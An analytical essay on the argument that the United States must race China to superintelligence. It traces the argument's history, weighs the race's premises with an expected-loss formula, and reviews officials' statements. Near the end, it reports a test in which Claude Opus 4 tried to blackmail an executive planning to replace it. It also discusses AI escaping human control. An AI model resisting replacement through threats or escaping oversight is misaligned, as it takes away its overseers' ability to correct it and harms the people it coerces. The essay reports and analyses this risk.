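# The argument that decisive AI power means racing China rather than showing restraint

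## What the argument claims and where it came from

Many American officials, technology executives and national-security writers believe the United States has to race China to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will gain decisive power over everyone else, and that China is close enough to get there first. They conclude that falling behind is the gravest danger AI poses and that slowing down is reckless.

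The argument became common in Washington in 2025, though its central concept comes from a 2014 philosophy book. Several of its key words have loose everyday meanings, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people use those words in different senses.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the race, describe superintelligence as AI that "vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks". Politicians often blur the two, but the alarming part of the argument depends on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country with AGI alone might draw its advantage from spreading the technology through its economy. A country that got AGI second could still do that well.

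The supposed route from one to the other is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that AI systems help with AI research, the better systems that result help more with the next generation, and the loop can widen from software to the design and manufacture of chips. They write that its early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. The loop matters to the race because a country that reaches AGI a few months early might be far ahead in ability by the time its rival reaches it.

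Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), gave the prize its name. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length, gives two examples of how a state might get one. Its AI might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattack, or might improve itself so fast that nobody could match the state's science. (Wang doubts that either would work before Chinese laboratories caught up.)

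Racing means building the most capable AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article, has never found the metaphor satisfactory, since it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. A decisive strategic advantage would be that finish line, a point beyond which nobody can catch the leader, so coming second would be the same as losing. Without such a point, the two countries are competing in the ordinary way and can overtake each other for decades. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage over China, which a government can pursue without such a race. They write that the dominant view in American politics in late 2024 was that the country should keep that general advantage.

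Restraint covers measures of very different cost:

- Regulation need not slow development much. California's SB 1047, a bill of 2024, would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them.
- A slower pace means delaying some steps, or moving computing power from new capabilities to safety research.
- In a unilateral pause, American developers stop and Chinese developers carry on.
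- In a verified mutual pause, both stop on agreed terms and each can check that the other has stopped. Rendall and colleagues regard the checking as the hard part, because states may refuse the monitoring it needs.

The race argument is most persuasive against a unilateral pause, but its proponents have mostly used it against regulation. For example, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", although the bill would have required testing rather than a pause.

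Three dangers also need to be distinguished. Adversary risk is the danger that a rival state, here China, gains decisive power through AI. Misuse risk is the danger that people use AI to do great harm, as a terrorist group might by designing a virus. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests in ways people can no longer stop. Writers who contrast it with adversary risk often call it accident risk. The AI doesn't have to be hostile, which Rendall and colleagues illustrate with the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of dam builders who flood an anthill without bearing the ants any malice. Racing is a response to adversary risk, and anyone who proposes it still has to explain what happens to the other two risks.

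### From Oxford to Washington

Fear of losing an AI race to China began separately from Bostrom's ideas. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, dates it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Xi Jinping told a study session that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", a line that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes. American defence officials and contractors took notice. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. At this stage the argument was about budgets and industrial strength, and arguments of that kind were already common in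 Washington.

Rivalry with China became linked to the idea of decisive advantage under President Biden. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that policymakers in 2021 and 2022 first worried about misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might also reach AGI first. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer names Jason Matheny among those who laid the groundwork. He had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. His career alone doesn't prove that the idea reached policymakers from there. But Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release that November, policy circles adopted beliefs from the same intellectual community, including that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly,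 and that whoever had it first would keep lasting dominance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published these claims together in June 2024. His 165-page *Situational Awareness* calls AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the race argument in full. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He reasons that superintelligent researchers could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. He thinks the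 leader could probably even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and shooting down its missiles.

Aschenbrenner argued that China was behind in 2024 but could still win, because it could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months unless American laboratories tightened their security. He called a safety treaty "fanciful", since any government that took superintelligence seriously would also see what it could gain by cheating.

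Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously. He expected "extreme safety risks" during the intelligence explosion and thought the United States might need to stop for six months in the middle of it, or give a large fraction of its computing power to safety research. He thought only a country well ahead could do this, because a two-year lead would leave time for safety work that a two-month lead would not. This position, safety through a lead, treats racing as a way to make caution possible. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a milder, related argument that October. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they liberalised.

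The argument lost its earlier caution when it became an official recommendation. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued its *2024 Report to Congress* with the approval of all 12 members. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders at the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation has no provision for safety and leaves unclear what the programme is supposed to build. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which is how most people use the term, but adds that they would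 surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman, writing a month later, thought the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in politics but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. The political mood was changing quickly, though. Biden's farewell address of 15 January 2025 warned of new threats from AI without safeguards and also insisted that America, not China, must lead. Days later Axios published what Biden's senior staff had said in private. According to the passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they had worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but had weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first.

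On 20 January, the day Donald Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to alarm Washington. The next day Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI and works for the Pentagon, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment" about DeepSeek, as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. In February two members of the Commission again made the case for the AGI programme, in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

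### The companies' part

Wang was selling something, as were many of the others. Transformer's investigation draws on an academic paper, *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The two share authors, so they count as one body of evidence, though a large one.

The most telling examples pair a warning about China with a request. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, during a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if they were restricted on matters such as facial recognition. OpenAI's 2025 submission for the Trump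 administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the rivalry, including looser copyright rules for training data. An article in Lawfare found the same reasoning in advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws, which included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

The defence contracts are weaker evidence. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. Transformer doesn't show that the warnings won the contracts, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy software. Personal ties are easier to document. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners behind the AGI recommendation, advised Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state. Aschenbrenner started an investment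 fund alongside his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy companies, chips and data centres his strategy would require.

Companies also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips so that China could not catch up. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls misguided and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company was probably using the race to support a policy it already wanted.

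Still, a defence contractor can be right about a threat it profits from. Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters believe the story while others may be inflating it. Aschenbrenner's fund doesn't show which group he belongs to, since someone who sincerely expected a trillion-dollar build-out would also invest in it. Eleven commissioners besides Helberg voted for the AGI programme. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research centres it lists as shaping the Biden administration's thinking on China.

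A speaker's motive matters most when listeners are asked to take his word for something. Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project was of this kind, as was Wang's statement to a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. A listener who can't check these claims has good reason to discount them. Aschenbrenner's chapter lays out its reasoning, so a reader can test each step without knowing what he owns. Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious charge is about Chinese policy, so it can also be tested regardless of who paid for the advertisements. He argues that the race for global dominance is largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and China has not been running this one.

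## The argument's premises and the comparison of two dangers

Whether China is running a race is only one of five claims that the case for racing depends on. In its strongest form the case goes as follows:

1. AI can give the country that leads in it decisive power over all others.
2. A country that loses the lead cannot win it back.
3. China will pursue this power whatever the United States does.
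4. A Chinese victory would be terrible and would last.
5. American restraint would raise the chance of that victory by more than it is worth in accidents avoided.

The argument concludes that the United States should race. Aschenbrenner's chapter comes closest to defending all five premises, while most other advocates defend one or two and assume the rest. Mateusz, who examined the argument in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, also noticed that people usually debate whether to race and treat the underlying claims as background assumptions.

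### What each premise claims

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as different in kind from other military technology. The United States could fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it with strength elsewhere, but he thinks nothing would make up for lacking superintelligence. A country could use it to speed up military research and to fill its factories with robots that make thousands of interceptors for every missile its enemy owns. Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument and identify two conditions it depends on. The leap in military power has to be sudden, because rivals would otherwise keep pace or attack the project before it was finished. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state could refuse American orders as long as it could destroy American cities.

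Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, states the second premise most plainly. Thiessen (2026) quotes him at length in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column for The Washington Post. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building them faster. But better AI builds better AI, so Brose thinks a country that fell behind could never catch up.

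A country that starts late falls further behind only if the country with better AI also improves at a faster rate, which is what an intelligence explosion would mean. Under steady exponential growth, where both countries' AI doubles in ability every year, a country that starts a year late stays a year behind. If leads do grow by themselves, China has the most to fear, because it is behind today. A short American delay would lose the United States the race only if it lasted longer than the American lead or if China stole enough technology to close the remaining gap.

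Some advocates of competing reject the second premise. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, respond to the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. They compare AI to the naval race before the First World War, in which Germany could answer one British dreadnought with two of its own. They call such a race indefinite because it has no finish line and either side can reverse a loss. They worry about a temporary gap. If Xi Jinping saw China level with the United States and didn't expect that to last, he might decide that he had to move on Taiwan now or never. This is a reason to stay ahead at every moment, but a war over Taiwan, though terrible, would be a far smaller loss than permanent rule over the world.

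Aschenbrenner claims less about China's intentions than the third premise requires. He wants the United States to assume a "full-throated" Chinese effort, which is a rule for planning under uncertainty. He also expects Chinese leaders to recognize the importance of AGI as they watch American companies automate software engineering and build trillion-dollar computing clusters. If he is right, China's effort depends partly on America's. But the argument requires that China would race even if America held back, because otherwise American restraint wouldn't give China a victory.

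For the fourth premise, Aschenbrenner describes a dictator whose robotic police and soldiers never disobey and whose lie detectors find every dissenter, so no coup or revolt could succeed. He admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He relies on its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. American officials have left out such qualifications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

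Advocates argue least for the fifth premise, although the conclusion depends on it most. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This warning covers the disadvantages of restraint but not its benefits. Brose acknowledges the other danger, but he says America must be as careful as humanly possible and also cannot slow down. Some precautions take no time, but others cause delay, such as testing a model for a month before using it. Brose's rule gives no way to decide whether such a delay is worthwhile.

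### Why decisive power does not settle the question

The first premise, that AI can give a country mastery over all others, makes racing seem necessary, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it also raises the stakes of losing control of the AI. If a system that can overcome a superpower's armed forces escaped control, it could overcome those of the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues make this point in terms of international relations. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an escaped superintelligence might take the top place in that hierarchy itself.

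The point is about how bad a loss of control would be. It doesn't show that one is likely, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood. An advocate of racing can consistently believe that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and easy to control. But the claim that it would be easy to control needs its own argument, and the AI's immense power would make being wrong about that more serious. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when, in theory, people would be most likely to lose control of it.

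Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to wreck human civilisation without reliably giving either country victory, since destroying an order takes less precision than imposing one. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger United States failed to get the government it wanted. So someone who doubts the first premise loses the main reason for racing but keeps most of the reasons for caution.

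### The comparison as a formula

Suppose the United States has to choose between racing (R) and some form of restraint (S). Let r be the chance that China gains a decisive advantage and keeps control of the AI that provides it. Let a be the chance that somebody, in either country, loses control of such a system. Lr and La are the sizes of the two losses. The expected loss from racing is rR × Lr + aR × La, and the expected loss from restraint is rS × Lr + aS × La. Racing is the better choice when its expected loss is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to:

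(rS − rR) × Lr > (aR − aS) × La

The left side of the inequality is the benefit of racing: the reduction in the chance of a Chinese victory, multiplied by how bad that victory would be. The right side is the harm: the increase in the chance of losing control, multiplied by how bad that would be. The first four premises are reasons to think that the left side is large. The fifth is that the left side is larger than the right.

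Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Racing | Restraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive Chinese advantage (r) | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Chance of loss of control (a) | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Suppose racing carries a 10% chance of a Chinese victory and a 15% chance of losing control of AI, while restraint carries chances of 30% and 5%. Racing then lowers the first danger by 20 percentage points and raises the second by 10, so it is better only if loss of control is less than twice as bad as a Chinese victory. If a Chinese victory counts as a loss of 100 and loss of control as a loss of 150, the expected loss is 32.5 from racing and 37.5 from restraint, so racing is better. If loss of control counts as a loss of 300, the expected losses are 55 and 45, so restraint is better.

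If racing raises the chance of losing control from 5% to only 6%, the limit rises from twice as bad to twenty times as bad. Two people could agree about everything to do with China and about how bad extinction would be, yet disagree about racing because one thinks haste adds ten percentage points of risk and the other thinks it adds one.

Only the differences enter the calculation, so some familiar figures are less useful than they look. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave a chance above 10% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. That is good evidence that experts take loss of control seriously, but the question was about the level of risk, and the choice depends on how much of that risk American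 policy could remove. If the chance were 40% whatever the United States did, the formula would favour racing. Roussel and colleagues use this survey and an older one to justify a 15% chance of catastrophe when a racing country wins. They also assume that a country that wins after pausing faces no such risk, which nothing in the surveys supports.

The result also depends on the kind of restraint available. If America pauses alone, r presumably goes up, but if both countries keep to a pause, r might go down, since a country that races can also lose. If it does, the left side is negative, and racing is worse if it adds any risk of losing control.

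A state's preference for conquest by a rival over destruction by AI can favour either racing or restraint, depending on the alternative to racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into AI hardware, uses a simple model in which the alternative is cooperation. The model counts conquest as no better than destruction, but the paper concedes that states would probably prefer conquest, and that allowing for this could make racing more tempting. This is because defeat is one of the risks of racing in that model, and a country will run that risk more readily if it can survive defeat. When the alternative is a unilateral pause, defeat is the risk of *not* racing, so the same preference favours restraint.

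A complete comparison would include more than two dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists several others, including a preventive war by a country that fears losing and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that individually do as their owners ask. Each would add a term to the right side if racing makes it more likely. Katzke and Futerman's worry about American democracy affects the left side instead. Whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home, and the more that power damaged American freedom, the smaller the difference between winning and losing would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, in favour of racing, that well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and that people would rather have these benefits sooner.

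### Four routes to racing

A person can accept the formula and reach "race" by four different routes, each with its own view of the chance of losing control.

The simplest is to deny that loss of control is a serious risk. If a is close to zero under either policy, the right side is too, and any reduction in the chance of Chinese victory is reason enough to race. Denial sits uneasily with the first premise, because it requires confidence that people will reliably control a machine capable of overpowering a nuclear state. Denial is also hard to recognise from slogans. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that Transformer quotes, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Someone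 could say either of these things whether they thought loss of control was a fantasy or almost as dangerous as China.

Some proponents of racing accept that AI is dangerous but judge that danger to be smaller than the danger of China taking the lead. In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (Washington Examiner, 2025), J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy grants that AI "can easily get out of control" and that licensing and preventive restraints are normal in normal times, but says that America can no longer risk them. Prasad and Welch want the United States to extend its lead unless existential safety concerns become overwhelming, though they don't explain what would count as overwhelming.

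Ranking the two dangers is a respectable position, but it depends on numbers more than the other positions do. An advocate has to estimate, at least roughly, how much restraint would help China, how much haste would add to the risk of an accident, and how the two losses compare. Waller gives none of these estimates. His examples are Chinese drones that destroy the B-2 bomber fleet from a nearby caravan park or assassinate American commanders on their way to work. A country could recover from these disasters, so they don't justify the very large Lr that his conclusion requires.

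Someone who argues from futility may think that losing control of AI is likely and would kill everyone, but holds that American restraint wouldn't prevent it because China would build the same system anyway. Then aR equals aS, the right side is zero, and racing is the better choice if it reduces the chance of Chinese victory at all. The size of La no longer matters, since America can't avoid the loss.

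For aR and aS to be exactly equal, American developers would have to contribute nothing to the risk. The model by Roussel and colleagues allows for something in between. Two states each race or pause, racing makes a state more likely to win, and the winner loses control 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. For equally capable rivals, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their equations give these results:

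| China's choice | Chance of a controlled Chinese victory if America pauses or races | Chance of loss of control if America pauses or races | Racing wins if loss of control is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| China pauses | 50% or 18% | 0% or 12% | 2.6 times as bad |
| China races | 69.5% or 42.5% | 12.3% or 15% | about 10 times as bad |

If China races, an American pause lowers the risk of an accident by less than three percentage points, because China will then probably win and run the risk itself. In this model, the argument that a unilateral pause would be futile is therefore mostly right, although restraint is still the better choice for anyone who thinks extinction is more than ten times as bad as defeat. That argument does not apply to a mutual pause, in which China stops too. The calculation also treats China's choice as fixed, but the main criticism of the race is that America's choice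 would influence China's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a technical reason why slowing down might not help. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need them as assistants, so slower AI development could slow safety research just as much. They reply that the time spent at each stage matters. If racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of finding out when a system is too dangerous to use, which is of little use to a country that has made itself unable to stop. This is a good reply, but how much the extra time helps is an empirical question.

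Aschenbrenner takes the remaining route, arguing that a lead provides safety. If racing makes loss of control less likely, aR is below aS and the right side becomes negative. Racing is then better on both counts. After the six-month stop that *Situational Awareness* allows for, a country that started with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead, but one that started with a two-month lead would be four months behind.

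This route has the most demanding conditions. Racing has to lengthen the lead, which it won't do if China speeds up by the same amount. The leader then has to recognise the moment to stop, and stop. Any part of the lead it uses for safety work no longer protects it against China, which matters a great deal if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months might be decisive. He accepts much of this, and expects that a narrow victory in a tight race would probably be pyrrhic. His argument therefore supports racing only where it produces a comfortable lead. He and Brose both favour racing now, but his whole safety plan is to slow down at the critical moment, which conflicts with Brose's rule that America cannot slow down.

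### Extinction against subjugation

It is hard to say how much worse, if at all, extinction is than life under a foreign dictatorship, partly because neither danger has a single outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes people who expect loss of control to end in extinction, the collapse of civilisation or, at the very least, humanity's permanent disempowerment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats extinction as the likely result and lists a stable global authoritarian regime as a separate catastrophe. If people survived under the rule of machines, their situation might resemble subjugation more than extinction.

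A Chinese victory could also have a range of outcomes. Aschenbrenner allows that China might leave other countries alone. If that were as likely as the worst case, and would do America little harm, Lr would be about half its worst-case value. The comparison would be unfair if it used the worst case for one danger and the average case for the other.

The probability and the loss must also describe the same event. Chinese models might well overtake American ones for a year, but that would be far less serious than Chinese rule over the world. Combining the probability of the more likely event with the loss from the worse one inflates the left side of the formula.

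Most writers on the subject think human extinction would be worse than everyone living under a Chinese dictatorship. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects states to share that preference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, but they leave this out of their payoffs, so their case against racing is more cautious than it could have been. Roussel and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting the cost of uncontrolled AI exceed the whole value of winning. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman did not, so it treated a catastrophe for all humanity as no worse than losing to a rival.

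How much worse human extinction would be than China gaining decisive power depends partly on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that it is morally right. A government that cares only about its own citizens would see them lose everything, or nearly everything, in either outcome. Someone who counts all people equally would also consider that extinction kills everyone in China and in the countries that never joined the race.

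Some people would reverse the order and say that permanent totalitarian rule is worse than death. In the first example above, that view clearly favors racing. It is defensible, particularly if AI makes repression as complete as Aschenbrenner fears. But it requires most lives under such a regime to be worse than death. More than a billion people already live under the Chinese Communist Party, and most of them presumably prefer this to being dead.

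The comparison also depends heavily on whether each loss is reversible. Extinction is permanent. Past dictatorships have all been open to revolt, coups or defeat by outsiders, but Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would remove basically all of these threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives some support to this claim. It describes how AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters, make it possible to bind future governments, and help shape what people want. A country stronger than the rest of the world combined might become a world government in practice, and with no competitors it could last for an extremely long time. None of these mechanisms is specific to China, so they are also a reason to worry about what an American winner would lock in.

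"Extremely long" is still different from permanent. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in any given century, it has about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand. People who care mainly about those now alive and their children will find little comfort in this, and for them Waller's prediction that America would not regain its sovereignty "in our lifetimes" is bad enough. For people who care about the whole human future, even a small chance of recovery in each century makes subjugation a much smaller loss than extinction. The two losses are close in size only if the chance of recovery is practically zero, and then the comparison depends on how good or bad life under the regime would be.

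Giving extinction enormous weight doesn't necessarily favour restraint, however. If loss of control is a thousand times as bad as a Chinese victory, a policy that makes that victory 20 percentage points less likely is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing control by less than 0.02 points. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. The ranking argument becomes almost impossible to defend, and the futility argument fails if American restraint would help even slightly. But the argument for safety through a lead becomes stronger, because even a small reduction in the chance of losing control would justify racing, whether or not China were a threat. For anyone who weighs the losses this way, the choice depends almost entirely on whether racing makes loss of control more or less likely.

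## What American officials said about catastrophic risk

Officials who favour the race rarely say how likely they think loss of control is, let alone whether racing makes it more likely. Listeners have to infer which route led someone to support the race (denial, ranking, futility or safety through a lead) from remarks about pauses, guardrails and China. A remark helps identify the route only if people who took one route would make it and people who took another probably wouldn't. Nearly everyone who wants to race says that America must beat China, so listeners learn very little from it.

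### Vance in Paris and Rome

Vice President JD Vance presented the new administration's view of AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He began by saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He thought power stations and chip factories would win the AI future, which he said "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

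Vance never mentioned loss of control, so he didn't directly deny that risk. The rules he attacked were mostly about other issues, such as European laws on misinformation and privacy. He also warned that large companies ask for safety regulation to protect their own position. On jobs, he promised that AI would never replace human beings. The dangers he took seriously came from authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, though he didn't name China.

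lmmx (2025), in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, gives the end of the speech in a version with machine-corrected grammar. Vance compared AI with a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands, he said, and tools for liberty in the right ones. A sabre never acts by itself, so the comparison covers adversary risk and misuse risk but leaves out loss of control. He added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Someone who thought loss of control was impossible could have given this speech, and so could someone who thought it was a serious problem for later.

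Three months later, Vance said more in a podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race with China can end with AI out of human control. He said he was worried, for example, that teenagers might prefer chatbots to people, that bank accounts might stop being secure, and that AI might disrupt communications in space.

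Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He excluded "the ultimate Skynet scenario", after the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance answered that he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

Vance accepted the scenario and gave a different reason for hesitating, so this isn't denial. But Douthat had removed the hardest part of the question. A person who finds a machine takeover absurd can still imagine a smaller failure, such as software that wrecks a banking system, and discuss a pause in response to it.

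Vance's argument fits ranking most closely, although he described only the danger of a Chinese victory and never weighed it against the danger of losing control of AI. He feared that a pause would leave Americans under Chinese domination, and "PRC-mediated" suggests AI that China still commands. His argument isn't quite futility, because he didn't say that China would cause the accident if America paused.

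He also phrased his objection as a question about whether China would pause. The objection would not apply if China did, so his answer is compatible with a verified mutual pause. His answer fits less well with his prediction a few minutes earlier that AI would change work slowly, much as cash machines changed the job of bank tellers without abolishing it. An AI powerful enough to enslave a superpower would presumably have a larger effect on the economy.

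People who worried about AI catastrophe disagreed about the exchange. Some thought *AI 2027* had failed completely if its purpose was to make officials take a pause seriously, since Vance treated a pause as something that might help China. They said policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will never choose the pause. Others found this uncharitable. They thought it remarkable that a vice president would consider a pause at all, given that Washington had spent over a decade treating each new technology as a contest with China, and they found his question about China reasonable.

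Vance's "I don't know" was a real concession, as the second reading holds, because he could easily have said no. But the interview offers little support for some of that reading's supporters' further claim that he understands how AI might escape control, since none of the worries he volunteered was about AI pursuing its own aims.

He later expressed a different kind of unease. In May 2026 he told NBC that AI raised profound questions, including about "the kind of wars that we'll fight", as quoted in Gizmodo's *With the flames of hell licking at his feet*. According to a news report reposted by the blog intuitivefred888 (2026), he hoped for moral leadership from the pope "if we make it through this successfully". That September he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*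 (2026). His examples were a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and people asking AI for marital advice. Someone can have these fears without believing that AI will escape human control.

### The House hearing of June 2025

Members of Congress discussed loss of control more openly. On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Its official transcript is *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight what he called a "rogue AI army". He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it is safe". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, called the hearing Congress's most "AGI-serious" discussion yet, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Congress Asks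 Better Questions*.

The three witnesses, who were not officials, each gave the committee a different way to think about the two dangers. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, granted that bad things could happen, but his "greater worry" was that Americans would be too slow because they would agonise over the risks. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation, though he gave no evidence. He also feared, unusually for a supporter of the race, that Chinese commanders might trust AI too much and start a war that it couldn't win for them. That danger would come from AI that was weaker than its owners believed, which is nearly the opposite of a decisive strategic advantage.

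Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that America was in two races, one for commercial and military advantage and one towards superintelligence. He wanted America to win the first through "deregulation and acceleration", but wrote in his prepared testimony that the second "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and thought America should be open to narrow talks with China if each side could verify what the other did.

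Beall's distinction lets someone be hawkish about China without wanting to race to superintelligence. But the same companies, chips and data centres serve both races, so accelerating one may speed up the other. Beall said he thought the danger starts when an AI system can design its own successors.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that winning the race with China was necessary but not sufficient. He described a test in which his company's model Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional firm, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. He said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests. He concluded that Americans could manage this risk at home but not in China.

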